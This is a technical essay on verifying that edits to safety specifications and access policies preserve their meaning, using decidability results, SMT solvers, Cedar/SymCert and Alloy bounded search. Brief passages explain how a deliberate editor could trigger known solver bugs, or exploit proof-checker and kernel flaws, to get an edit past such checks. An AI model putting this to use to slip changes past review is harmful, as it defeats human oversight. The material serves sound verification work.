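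Two small Petri nets can take a long time to compare, because a small net can have a very large number of states. A Petri net consists of *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, each of which removes a token from every one of its input places and adds one to every output place. In a model of a warehouse, tokens could stand for waiting orders and free robots, and a transition called "pack" could use up one of each. The state of the net, its *marking*, is the number of tokens in every place. If no place can ever hold more than one token, a net with 40 places has at most 2⁴⁰ markings, or about a trillion. Because the number of markings is finite, both bisimulation and trace equivalence, which requires only that the two nets can produce the same sequences of events, are decidable. Esparza and Nielsen (2024) report that deciding bisimulation for such nets takes exponential time in the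 size of the net, and deciding trace equivalence takes exponential space. Their survey, *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets*, dates from the 1990s and was posted online later.

Most comparisons between Petri nets become undecidable when the number of tokens has no limit, as with orders that may pile up indefinitely. Michel Hack proved this in the 1970s for *marking equivalence*, the question of whether two nets can reach the same markings. He reduced Hilbert's tenth problem to this question, using the fact that Petri nets can, in a weak sense, compute polynomials.

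A net can't check that a place is empty, so the obvious proof of undecidability, in which a net imitates a general-purpose computer, fails. In 1994 Petr Jančar found a proof that avoids this problem. His nets imitate a simple computer but can also act as though a place were empty when it isn't. For each such computer he built two slightly different nets that are equivalent exactly if the computer never stops. This shows that marking equivalence is undecidable with only five unbounded places, and that trace equivalence and bisimulation are undecidable with two. Esparza and Nielsen listed trace equivalence with a single unbounded place as open. Hofman, Mayr and Totzke have since proved that the one-way version, whether one net's traces include all of the other's, is undecidable with a single unbounded place.

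Jančar's results on traces and bisimulation apply to *labelled* nets, in which different transitions can produce the same visible event. If every transition has its own name, both comparisons become decidable. An engineer could therefore replace the event "deliver" with "robot 1 delivers" and "robot 2 delivers". The comparison would then report a change when the robots swap jobs, even if nobody cares which one makes a delivery. The comparison could also be extremely slow, because Hack's method relies on deciding whether a net can reach a particular marking. *Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters* (2026) cites a proof that this can take time comparable to the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

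A more demanding relation can be easier to check. For what Esparza and Nielsen call BPP-nets, in which every transition has exactly one input place, trace equivalence is undecidable but bisimulation, which distinguishes more pairs of nets, is decidable. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, another survey, cites a proof that deciding bisimulation for these nets is PSPACE-complete.

*Place Bisimilarity is Decidable, Indeed!* (2021) takes this idea further with a relation that matches places instead of whole markings. A net can have infinitely many markings but has only finitely many places, so a program can examine every possible matching. *A Decidable Equivalence for a Turing-complete, Distributed Model of Computation* (2021) extends the relation to nets that can check whether a place is empty and can therefore carry out any computation. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem,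 because the relation depends partly on how the net is built, not only on what it does. For the same reason, it sometimes treats nets as different when a reviewer would want to treat them as the same.

### Markov chains and decision processes

A labelled Markov chain moves between states at random, with fixed probabilities, and each move produces a visible event. Two such chains are equivalent if they give every sequence of events the same probability. A program can decide equivalence in polynomial time, even though there are infinitely many sequences. The method goes back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger and Azaria Paz, and Wen-Guey Tzeng later gave a fast version.

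Suppose the chains have m and n states. Each sequence of events has a list of m + n numbers, which give the probability that each chain has produced the sequence and ended in each of its states. The chains agree on the sequence if the first m numbers have the same sum as the last n. Each further event changes the list by a fixed linear rule. At most m + n such lists can be linearly independent, and if the chains agree on sequences whose lists generate all the others, they agree on every sequence. Therefore, if two chains with 100 states each differ, they differ on some sequence of at most 199 events.

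The one-way question can be undecidable even when equality is decidable, although two one-way checks are enough to establish equality. This is the case for *probabilistic automata*, which receive a sequence of commands and respond to each at random. Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) point out in *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* that a program can decide whether two automata accept every sequence with the same probability, but not whether one always accepts with at most the probability of the other. If "accept" means that somebody gets hurt, a checker can always tell whether an edit has changed the risk of any command sequence. It can also find a sequence that has become riskier, if there is one, by trying them in turn, but it can't always establish that no sequence has become riskier.

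In a Markov decision process, a controller chooses among several moves in each state, and chance then decides the result. Fijalkow and colleagues asked whether, for every strategy in one process, some strategy in the other gives all sequences of events the same probabilities. Applied to an edit, this means checking whether the old model could already produce every pattern of behaviour that the new one can. The problem is undecidable even if the new model gives the controller no choices, but it can be decided in polynomial time if the old model gives none. It is also decidable, with complexity between NP and PSPACE, if strategies may depend only on the current state. However, a strategy in the old model may need unlimited memory to match the new one, so this restriction can produce false alarms, in which the check reports new behaviour that the old model could already produce.

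Two papers from 2026 deal with easier questions. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* considers whether equivalence holds under every strategy. Earlier work had shown that this takes polynomial time, and the paper tightens the bound slightly by translating the question into one about Markov chains. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* compares processes whose next step may depend on their history, under one particular policy. It assumes that a finite automaton can summarise everything relevant about the history. A program then explores the pairs of automaton states that the policy can reach and compares their outputs. Its running time is proportional to the number of states in the first automaton times the number in the second, times the number of actions, times the number of observations. With 100 states in each automaton, ten actions and 20 possible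 observations, that is about two million steps. If the processes differ, the program returns a shortest witness. The verdict holds only for that policy, so an engineer who retrains the AI system has to repeat the comparison.

A controller often sees only part of the state. For example, a robot's camera may not show a child behind the sofa. A program can still decide in polynomial time whether two such *partially observed* models predict the same observations for every sequence of actions, using the same linear algebra as for Markov chains. For safety, it usually matters more whether any policy can exceed a given probability of harm. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that this question is undecidable if the process may run for an unlimited time. If the controller sees the whole state, a program can decide it in polynomial time.

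A time limit makes the question decidable for partially observed models, but it remains computationally hard. If the limit is no larger than the number of states, the question is PSPACE-complete for a single controller. Dalrymple's list also includes processes with several controllers that each see something different. For these, the same question is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time method exists.

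### Timed and hybrid systems

Some safety rules contain deadlines, such as "slow to speed 3 within two seconds of someone coming near". A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with clocks that it can reset and compare with constants. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced the model in the early 1990s, showed that its infinitely many clock readings can be sorted into finitely many groups. Two readings can go in the same group if they have the same whole-number parts and their fractional parts come in the same order, because the automaton can reach the same states from either. A program can therefore decide whether the automaton ever reaches a dangerous state.

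Alur and Dill also proved that it's undecidable whether two timed automata accept the same timed sequences. The problem comes from nondeterminism, where an automaton may have several possible moves after the same event, and the right one can depend on which clock reading will matter later. If the old version is deterministic, a program can decide whether it permits everything the new version does. Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell showed that this is also possible for finite sequences if the old version has only one clock. Timed bisimulation is decidable for all timed automata.

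Building a system to meet a timed specification can be harder than comparing two specifications. *One-clock synthesis problems* (2026) settles an open question by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every specification written as a nondeterministic automaton with one clock, whether a controller exists. It remains open whether an algorithm can always decide if some deterministic automaton separates two nondeterministic ones, accepting everything the first accepts and nothing the second accepts.

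Hybrid systems combine a finite set of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", with quantities that change continuously, such as position or temperature. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1995 that no general method can decide whether even simple hybrid systems can reach a dangerous state. Equivalence is therefore undecidable too, because a model with a "crash" event has the same behaviours as a copy without that event exactly if the original can never crash.

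Henzinger and colleagues found a class of systems for which it is decidable whether a system can reach a dangerous state. In this class, each quantity changes at a rate between constant bounds, and the system resets the quantity whenever those bounds change. The class includes a tank that fills at between two and three litres a minute, but not a robot that keeps its position when it starts braking. Comparing timed sequences is still undecidable for this class, because it contains all timed automata.

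Dalrymple's list goes further, to partial differential equations and programs in a general-purpose probabilistic language. Rice's theorem applies directly to the programs. For the equations, the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result on universal computation in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. If a fluid under suitable forces can carry out any computation, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the flow will ever reach a given condition.

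### Working within the limits

An undecidability proof shows that no single algorithm can handle every pair of specifications, but the pair a reviewer is comparing may still be easy to decide. For any single pair, a program that always prints "equivalent" or one that always prints "different" gives the right answer, though it may be hard to know which. Most edits leave most of a specification unchanged, and few safety rules have exceptions that depend on open mathematical problems such as Goldbach's conjecture. A checker for an undecidable language may therefore decide nearly all the pairs that arise in practice, but its users can't know in advance which ones it will fail to decide.

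An organisation that needs an answer every time can restrict the language until every pair is decidable, as Amazon did with its access-policy language Cedar. Some rules then become awkward or impossible to write. For example, a robot's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so a natural rule would require v² ≤ k·d, where v is the speed, d is the distance to the nearest person and k is a constant. A language restricted to linear arithmetic doesn't allow v². If the robot has only 11 possible speeds, an engineer can write 11 linear cases instead, such as "if v = 4, then k·d ≥ 16". If k also depends on the floor, the list needs a case for each combination of speed and floor, and a long list is easy to get wrong.

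This is probably still worthwhile for the most important rules. An engineer can generate a long list of cases from a short formula and check the list by machine, but a rule that nobody can compare with its previous version is hard to maintain safely. World models are harder to restrict. If a model leaves out friction because the language can't express it, the result may be a decidable question about a model that doesn't match the real robot.

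Another approach is to keep the language and check a different relation, such as place bisimilarity for Petri nets. For nonlinear rules without quantifiers, a checker can treat whole-number variables as real numbers. An answer of "equivalent" is still reliable, because versions that are equivalent over the reals are also equivalent over the whole numbers. But the checker will report some false differences, such as one between "v ≤ 3" and "v < 4". If the checker instead limits time, memory or the number of objects, any difference it finds is real, but it may miss one just beyond the limit.

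The author of an edit can also supply a proof that the versions are equivalent. Checking a proof is decidable even where finding one isn't, which is perhaps why Dalrymple's call asks for ways to verify relations between models rather than a program that always discovers them. The author then has to find the proof, and for some languages one may not exist. In nonlinear integer arithmetic without quantifiers, for example, a search will eventually find any difference between two versions. If a reliable proof system could also prove every equivalence, the question would be decidable, and it is known not to be. Every reliable proof system for this arithmetic therefore leaves some true equivalences unproved.

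A checker can also answer "unknown", meaning that it stopped without deciding. This answer gives no information about whether the versions differ. A checker that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong and would technically be both sound and complete, so how often a checker gives a definite answer also matters when choosing one.

The safe policy is to treat "unknown" as "changed" and send the edit to a person. For Vatsa and colleagues' access policies, this would have added only 26 pairs to the 394 that the solver found to differ. Treating "unknown" as "unchanged" would let an edit skip review just because it was too complicated to analyse.

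If a checker returns "unknown" for many harmless edits, the burden on reviewers grows, and they may start approving edits without much thought because they see few real changes. Authors can reduce this burden by splitting a large edit into small steps. A checker may be able to settle every step even when it can't settle the whole edit at once, and if each version is equivalent to the one before it, the last is equivalent to the first.

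## Checking two versions with an SMT solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, strings, sets and similar data and looks for values that make it true. If it finds them, it prints "sat" and lists them. If it shows that none exist, it prints "unsat".

Comparing two versions takes two of these searches. An engineer translates the old version into a formula A and the new one into a formula B, with the same variables in both. The engineer then runs the solver on "A and not B", where any solution is a behaviour that the edit removed, and on "B and not A", where any solution is a behaviour that it added.

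| A and not B | B and not A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | unsat | equivalent |
| sat | unsat | stricter |
| unsat | sat | looser |
| sat | sat | incomparable |

The solver may also return "unknown" or run out of time on either query, but one definite answer can be enough. If "B and not A" is unsat, the edit allows nothing that A ruled out, and a reviewer who is worried only about new dangers can stop there, so it makes sense to run that query first and give it most of the time. A third query, on B alone, catches an edit that makes the rules impossible to satisfy.

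### Two edits to the robot's rule

Most solvers accept a common input language called SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. This is the first query for the edit that changes "if near, then v ≤ 3" to "if near, then v < 3":

```
(declare-const near Bool)
(declare-const v Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 v) (<= v 10)))

(define-fun A () Bool (=> near (<= v 3)))
(define-fun B () Bool (=> near (< v 3)))

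(assert (and A (not B)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The third line is the background assumption that speeds run from 0 to 10. For the second query, the engineer replaces `(and A (not B))` with `(and B (not A))`. For the edit that swaps permissions, the engineer changes only the definition of B, to `(ite near (<= v 5) (<= v 8))`, where "ite" means "if, then, else".

| New version | A and not B | B and not A | Outcome |
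|---|---|---|---|
| if near, then v < 3 | sat: near = true, v = 3 | unsat | stricter |
| if near, v ≤ 5; otherwise v ≤ 8 | sat: near = false, v = 9 | sat: near = true, v = 4 | incomparable |

The solver returns only one witness per query, and for the swap it could also have returned speeds 10 and 5. A reviewer who wants the fastest newly permitted speed near people can add "v > 4" and run the query again, which gives 5. Adding "v > 5" then gives "unsat", so 5 is the maximum.

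Leaving out the assumption about speeds can change the outcome. Suppose the new rule is "if near, v ≤ 5; otherwise v ≤ 10". The robot can't exceed 10 anyway, so this edit only loosens the rule. But without the third line of the query, the solver can return near = false and v = 11 as a behaviour that the edit removed, which makes the versions look incomparable. An engineer will notice a speed of 11, but when a false assumption hides a difference, the solver returns no example that would reveal the mistake.

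### How the solver searches

Solvers combine a search over true and false with specialised procedures for arithmetic, strings and other kinds of data. The harmless edit, which rewrites the robot's rule as "if v > 3, then not near", shows how they work together. For this edit, "A and not B" amounts to two requirements:

- near is false, or v ≤ 3 (this is A)
- near is true, and v > 3 (this is "not B")

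The solver first treats "near", "v ≤ 3" and "v > 3" as three unrelated flags. The second requirement makes "near" and "v > 3" true, and the first then makes "v ≤ 3" true. The solver passes this combination to its arithmetic procedure, which finds that no number is both at most 3 and greater than 3. It records that these two flags can't both be true and resumes the search. No combinations remain, so the solver returns "unsat".

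In practice a solver would immediately detect that "v > 3" is the opposite of "v ≤ 3", but it handles less obvious conflicts in this way. Each recorded conflict rules out every combination that contains it, so a solver can often settle a formula with thousands of flags after trying a tiny fraction of the combinations.

The arithmetic procedure works well for linear formulas. When the variables must be whole numbers, it typically searches for a solution among the real numbers first. If it finds v = 3.5, it splits the problem into v ≤ 3 and v ≥ 4 and searches each part.

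Rules that multiply whole-number variables together, such as v² ≤ k·d, are harder to check. This kind of arithmetic is undecidable in general, so solvers rely on partial methods like replacing the products with linear approximations.

Quantifiers cause a different problem. Suppose the robot's rule is "for every person p, if p is within two metres, then v ≤ 3". To use this rule, the solver has to choose which people to substitute for p. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that solvers choose by matching patterns against the terms in the query. This heuristic can miss a substitution the proof needs, and its success depends on how the query is written, so renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can turn a successful proof into a timeout. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that code there stopped passing verification after small, apparently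 unrelated edits.

This is awkward for comparing versions, because a harmless rewording may make the solver time out. But some of these failures can be fixed. Cebeci and colleagues (2025) examined 11 queries on which the solver Z3 was unstable and traced six of them to bugs in Z3, all of which were fixed with three corrections.

Strings are difficult because they can have any length, and rules about file names often contain wildcards. The solver must work out a string's length and contents together, and some combinations of string operations are undecidable. Using several solvers can help, because one may easily answer a query that another cannot. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that AWS uses four solvers for its access policies.

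### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

Amazon's authorization language Cedar avoids most of these difficulties by design. Every Cedar rule that passes a type check translates into a formula that solvers can decide (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

Cedar rules govern requests. Each request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource, and it can include extra facts such as the time. A permit rule grants the requests that match it, and a forbid rule refuses them. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If P₁, ..., Pₘ are the conditions of the permit rules and F₁, ..., Fₙ those of the forbid rules, the whole set of rules has the formula

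(P₁ or ... or Pₘ) and not (F₁ or ... or Fₙ)

The robot's speed limit could be written as a permit rule that allows moving and a forbid rule that blocks moving faster than 3 when a person is near.

This formula shows that adding a permit rule or deleting a forbid rule can never remove a permission. Edits that do several things at once are harder to judge. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which presents an open-source tool for comparing Cedar policies, gives the example of a photo-sharing app. The original rule lets users view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and isn't private. To make this easier to read, a developer splits it into three rules: permit owners, permit PNG and JPEG files, and forbid private photos. Write o for "the user owns the photo", i for "it is a PNG or JPEG file" and p for "it is private". The two versions are then

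old: o or (i and not p)

new: (o or i) and not p

The query "old and not new" has a solution in which o and p are both true, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. "New and not old" has no solution, and the tool reports that the new version is less permissive. The developer can repair the new version by deleting the forbid rule and adding "unless private" to the rule about PNG and JPEG files. The tool then reports that the versions are equivalent.

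Each of the three rules looks reasonable on its own. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues point out in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that nobody can establish that a policy is correct by checking its statements one at a time, because any statement that denies access may overlap with one that allows it.

A Cedar witness often has to include data about users as well as a request. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do app lets all users create lists and see which lists they own, but a forbid rule stops interns from creating lists. An engineer merges these into one permit rule that excludes interns. The witness is a request by an intern, Aaron, to see which lists he owns, and the data recording that he is an intern. The old version allows this request, but the new one refuses it because it excludes interns from both actions instead of only from creating lists.

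### Keeping the translation decidable

Cedar has no general loops. Its integers are 64-bit, so the solver never has to search an infinite range of numbers. Strings, sets and records correspond directly to types the solver supports.

The hierarchy of users and groups took more work. In Cedar, a user can belong to a team, and that team to a larger one. The translation represents this with a function that gives, for each entity, the set of groups above it. The solver can choose any such function, including impossible ones. If an engineer checks whether team A can be in team B while B is in A, the solver returns "sat". This is a false alarm, because Cedar doesn't allow such cycles.

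The obvious remedy needs quantifiers, which lead to timeouts and "unknown" answers. It adds two constraints that apply to all teams: no team is inside itself, and if s is in t, then s is also in every group that contains t.

Cutler and colleagues solve this by using the fact that a rule can examine only finitely many entities, which they call its *footprint*. The constraints need to hold only for these entities, so the translation can write out each constraint for them individually. In the example, the footprint is just A and B. If A is in B and B is in A, the second constraint implies that A is in itself, which the first forbids, so the solver correctly returns "unsat". The number of constraints grows roughly with the square of the footprint's size, but none of them contains a quantifier. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, translating and solving a query took 75 milliseconds on average.

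### SymCert: proving that the checker is right

Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that their translation was correct. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, went further and wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. For each kind of analysis, Torlak proved two theorems, both of which assume that the solver's answers are correct:

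- Soundness: if the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every well-formed combination of request and data.
- Completeness: if the analysis returns a counterexample, that counterexample is well-formed and violates the property.

"Well-formed" here means that the data contains every entity it refers to and that the group hierarchy has no cycles.

Completeness is difficult because the solver's functions cover infinitely many possible entities, while a real application has finitely many. Torlak's example is a learning platform with a rule that lets anyone take an introductory computer science course. The analysis checks whether this rule refuses every request. The solver finds a request that the rule allows, for a course called "Lean 101" in the categories "CS" and "All". But its solution also puts every other possible course in these two categories, and every category in "All",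 including "All" itself.

SymCert turns this into a usable witness in two stages. It first keeps the solver's choices for the entities in the footprint, such as "Lean 101" and "CS", and removes every other entity from all groups, so the category "All" is no longer inside itself. This repair can't affect whether the rule allows the request, because evaluating the rule never involves anything outside its footprint.

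SymCert then collects every entity that appears in the rules, the request or the repaired solution, and discards the rest. This collection is finite because a solver represents each function as a short table with a default value for all other inputs. The result is an ordinary request with a small amount of data, which a developer can run through Cedar to confirm the difference.

Torlak used SymCert to build and verify five analyses for a service at AWS. They check whether a set of policies

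- refuses every request
- allows every request
- allows everything that another set allows
- is equivalent to another set
- never allows a request that another set allows

Running the third analysis in both directions gives the four outcomes of the two-query method.

The framework took 158 hours to write and 505 hours to prove correct, but the five analyses then took one working day in total. Proving it correct also exposed subtle bugs in the translation, including some caused by shortcuts for simplifying formulas and by error handling. Torlak considers such bugs hard to catch through testing alone.

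Torlak tried a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. In each application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The largest batch, 448 queries, took seven seconds. The applications had at most 15 policies each, so these times are weak evidence of how long much larger sets would take. The tool found problems in three of the eight applications, including rules that had no effect because other rules already covered the same requests. Cedar's own developers had written these examples for others to learn from, so ordinary policies probably contain more such mistakes.

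The same queries can compare a version with a fixed standard instead of the previous version. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to write Cedar policies, points out that many requirements can also be written as Cedar policies. A team could therefore write one policy that describes the most it would ever want to allow, and check that every new version refines it. This would catch a series of small loosenings that each looked acceptable when compared only with the version before.

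### Zelkova and policies that depend on each other

Zelkova is an older AWS tool for the language AWS customers use to control access to their cloud resources. Torlak reports that it runs a billion times a day. It also translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers, but its translation is sound but not complete. If Zelkova shows that two policies are equivalent, they are, but when it reports a difference, there may be no real request that the two policies treat differently.

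Erring toward false alarms is better for security, because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while a missed difference could expose private data. Torlak believes the methods used to verify SymCert would also work for Zelkova.

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS often combines several to reach a decision. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, account 222 owns a photo store whose policy grants access to account 111 as a whole. Ace, a role in account 111, has a policy that allows it to read the photos. AWS lets Ace read them because account 111 can pass on the access it has received. Analysing each policy on its own would give the result that the photo store's policy refuses Ace, since it doesn't mention Ace by name. Requiring both policies to allow the request would then lead to the wrong conclusion that Ace can't read the photos.

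The effect of an edit to Ace's policy therefore depends on the photo store's policy, so a comparison has to include both. Barnett and colleagues built a model of the whole decision process, and it agreed with AWS's software on all of the roughly 1,500 test cases they ran. AWS's official documentation turned out to be wrong or incomplete in two situations, and AWS has since changed it.

One Amazon team uses the model to check proposed changes to organisation-wide policies before they take effect. The team's tool looks for new access that nobody should have and for lost permissions that applications need. The model's median response time across all the services that use it is 182 milliseconds.

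### When the solver is wrong

SymCert's theorems assume that the solver is correct, but solvers contain bugs. Researchers find them with fuzzers, which generate huge numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes and wrong answers. *Once4All* (2025) reports 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, two of the most widely used solvers. Most were crashes, which are fairly harmless here because a crashed solver doesn't give a verdict. But four were *soundness bugs*, meaning that the solver wrongly answered "sat" or "unsat". Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. *CAST Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (2026) found another 42 bugs in the same two solvers in 90 days, including 12 soundness bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reported 20 bugs in each solver from a six-month campaign, and the developers confirmed 37 of the 40.

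A typical answer may still be reliable despite these counts. Winterer and Su (2024) describe both solvers as very reliable after hundreds of such corrections, but they also show a formula that exposes a critical soundness bug in cvc5.

A wrong "sat" is easy to catch by checking the witness. For example, Maltsis and Winterer found that Z3 returned "sat" for a formula involving a cosine, but gave values that didn't satisfy it. A wrong "unsat" is more dangerous because it comes with nothing to check. If it occurs on "B and not A", an edit that loosens a rule will look harmless. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that Z3, with certain non-default settings, returned "unsat" for solvable whole-number problems involving division.

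Dedicated equivalence checkers have had similar bugs. Chip designers use commercial tools to confirm that a circuit does the same as the program it is based on, and they approve designs on the strength of the result. Donaldson's team tested these tools with Equifuzz, which generates complicated designs that are equivalent, by construction, to trivial ones. When a tool wrongly reported a difference, its output often included the incorrect value it had calculated for the design. The researchers then used the tool to check whether the design computed that value, and it sometimes reported that it had proved this false claim. The manufacturers have since fixed the bugs.

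Donaldson isn't fully convinced that bugs in such tools are very dangerous in practice. This doubt seems reasonable for ordinary edits, because fuzzers mostly find bugs with formulas that no engineer would write. The risk is greater when someone wants to get an edit past the checker, because they can word a rule to trigger a bug they know about.

### Checking the solver's proof

A solver can justify "unsat" by producing a proof, or *certificate*, which a separate program checks. For the harmless edit to the robot's rule, the proof that "A and not B" has no solution could have four steps:

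1. near is true (from "not B")
2. v > 3 (from "not B")
3. v ≤ 3 (from A and step 1)
4. contradiction (from steps 2 and 3)

A checker only has to recognise valid proof steps, so it can be much simpler than a solver, which has to find them. If the checker is correct, a bug in the solver may make the certificate fail the check, but it can't make a false "unsat" pass.

Support for certificates is still incomplete. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates cvc5's proofs into Lean step by step, so that Lean's kernel can check them. The tool supports around 200 of cvc5's proof rules, or about 30%, and leaves any step it can't translate for the user to prove. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) instead has Lean build its own proof using hints from the solver, but this doesn't always succeed. A team that insisted on certificates would therefore have to treat some correct "unsat"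 answers as "unknown".

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found that one of them, lrat-trim, would accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula had no solutions. A correct proof may also be about the wrong formula. The same paper describes a new solver, Sundance, that ignores the SMT-LIB commands "push" and "pop", which mark assertions as temporary. Engineers often use these commands to run both comparison queries from one file. They assert "A and not B", check it, withdraw it, and do the same with "B and not A". Sundance would combine the two assertions, which no behaviour can satisfy together. It would therefore return "unsat" with a valid proof for every pair of versions, and every edit would appear to preserve the specification's meaning. To prevent this, the certificate checker has to read the original file itself instead of relying on the solver's interpretation.

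### What users still have to trust

AWS runs a version of SymCert in production that was translated from Lean into Rust, and nobody has proved that the translation is exact. Instead, engineers use *differential testing*, running both versions on the same random inputs every day and comparing the results. Cutler and colleagues report that this kind of testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar as a whole. Testing makes a mismatch less likely but can't rule one out. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which generates verified code for a less expressive kind of access rule, concedes that its own approach and Cedar's "both relocate" trust rather than eliminate it.

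SymCert's users also have to trust the solver and the 566 lines of unverified code that connect it to the rest of the framework. Certificates could remove the need to trust the solver, but users would still have to trust Lean's kernel, which has had bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two within a week. Either would have let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

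A second, independently written proof checker offers some protection because it is unlikely to have the same bugs. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers at once. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the other kernel bug, demonstrated this with Lean and an external checker called nanoda.

Donaldson points out that no proof checker can detect a mistake in the specification itself. If both versions of the robot's rule define "near" as within two metres, and the robot needs three metres to slow down, a solver can correctly find them equivalent even though neither is safe.

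## Comparing large specifications: bounded search and reuse of unchanged parts

An SMT solver can compare two versions of a robot's speed rule in milliseconds, but it may never finish on a specification with hundreds of definitions that refer to one another. Engineers can then settle for checking small cases, or compare only the parts that an edit could have affected.

### Searching up to a chosen size

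Alloy is a language for describing kinds of objects and the relations between them. Its tool, the Alloy Analyzer, looks for arrangements of objects that fit a description. The user chooses a *scope*, the largest number of objects of each kind to consider. Li et al. explain that fixing the scope allows the Analyzer to translate the description into propositional logic and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true.

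Suppose several robots share a building, and a robot sometimes waits at a doorway for another to move. If the waiting forms a loop, none of the robots in it will ever move again. The old rule forbids loops of any length. An editor finds it hard to read and replaces it with three plainer rules: no robot waits for itself, no two robots wait for each other, and no three robots wait in a loop. In Alloy, the search for newly permitted behaviour looks like this:

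```
sig Robot { waitsFor: set Robot }

pred oldRule { no r: Robot | r in r.^waitsFor }
pred newRule {
  no r: Robot | r in r.waitsFor
  no r: Robot | r in r.waitsFor.waitsFor
  no r: Robot | r in r.waitsFor.waitsFor.waitsFor
}

run { newRule and not oldRule } for 3
```

The symbol `^` stands for a chain of any length. With up to three robots, the SAT solver finds no pattern of waiting that one rule permits and the other forbids. With four, it finds one that only the new rule permits, a ring in which each robot waits for the next. Four robots can wait for one another in 65,536 patterns, of which the old rule permits 543 and the new rule 549. The six extra patterns are all the same ring with the robots in a different order. If the editor had listed every loop of up to ten robots, the versions would have agreed up to scope 10 and differed at scope 11.

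Any witness that a bounded search finds is therefore reliable, but finding none shows only that the versions are equivalent up to that size. Raising the scope from four robots to five increases the number of possible waiting patterns from 65,536 to about 34 million, and with ten robots there are about 10³⁰. A SAT solver skips most of them, but its running time can still grow exponentially. A contributor to *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion on the Alloy forum, suggests three to five objects of each kind. Users can set a different scope for each kind, so an engineer worried about loops could allow eight robots but only one building.

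In the example, both versions declare robots the same way and differ only in their rules. Real edits also change the declarations, for instance by adding a new kind of object. In *Semantic Comparisons of Alloy Models*, Ringert and Waqee (2020) merge the two versions into one Alloy model that can represent either. The merged model must declare each kind of object once, loosely enough for both versions, and put anything specific to one version into a separate condition. Their tool then generates the commands for the comparison. The edit is a refactoring if the versions are equivalent, a refinement if the new one is stricter and an extension if it is looser.

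A mistake in the merging could make all these answers wrong, so Ringert and Waqee wrote a second program that lists the arrangements one model permits and checks whether another model accepts them. They evaluated the method on models from two earlier studies of changing Alloy specifications and from Alloy's public collection.

Maoz and colleagues' tool for class diagrams also uses Alloy. *On Implementing Open World Semantic Differencing for Class Diagrams* extends it to open-world readings, either by running another bounded search or by transforming the diagrams so that the original closed-world comparison gives the right answer.

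### The small-scope hypothesis

Users of bounded search rely on the *small-scope hypothesis*, which holds that a high proportion of errors show up in some small example. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) tested it in a way that closely resembles comparing versions. They took 20 benchmark problems written as answer-set programs, a kind of logic program whose rules describe the solutions to a problem. For each, they created up to 300 copies, each with one small random change, such as a deleted rule or a renamed variable, and compared every copy with the original on all permitted inputs up to a given scope.

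| Problem | Altered copies caught at each scope |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at 5, 77% at 6, 78% at 7 |
| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Extracting information with a grammar | 1% at 10, 26% at 11, 47% at 12, 75% at 13 |

For most problems the rate levelled off at a small scope, and Oetsch and colleagues concluded, partly from checking samples by hand, that the remaining copies were equivalent to the original. This supports the hypothesis, but the right scope varied a lot between problems. On the labyrinth problem, stopping at scope 7 would have made nearly all the altered copies seem equivalent. They suggest starting with a scope equal to the number of constants the program mentions plus the largest number of variables in any rule, though their programs needed a little more. They also proved that no algorithm can always determine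 whether a given scope is enough, even for a simple class of logic programs.

Bounded search probably catches random one-step changes more easily than some deliberate edits. If an editor lists only the cases up to three, for example, the two versions first differ at four, and a search with a scope of 3 misses the difference.

In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write TLA+ specifications for 48 open-source systems and search them for bugs. For 187 of the bugs, the search returned the shortest sequence of steps leading to the failure. The median length was nine steps, and 90% of the sequences had at most 18. These sequences are short, but a search that stopped after eight steps would have missed at least half of these bugs. The figures also leave out any bug too deep for the search to reach, and they measure the number of steps, not the number of objects.

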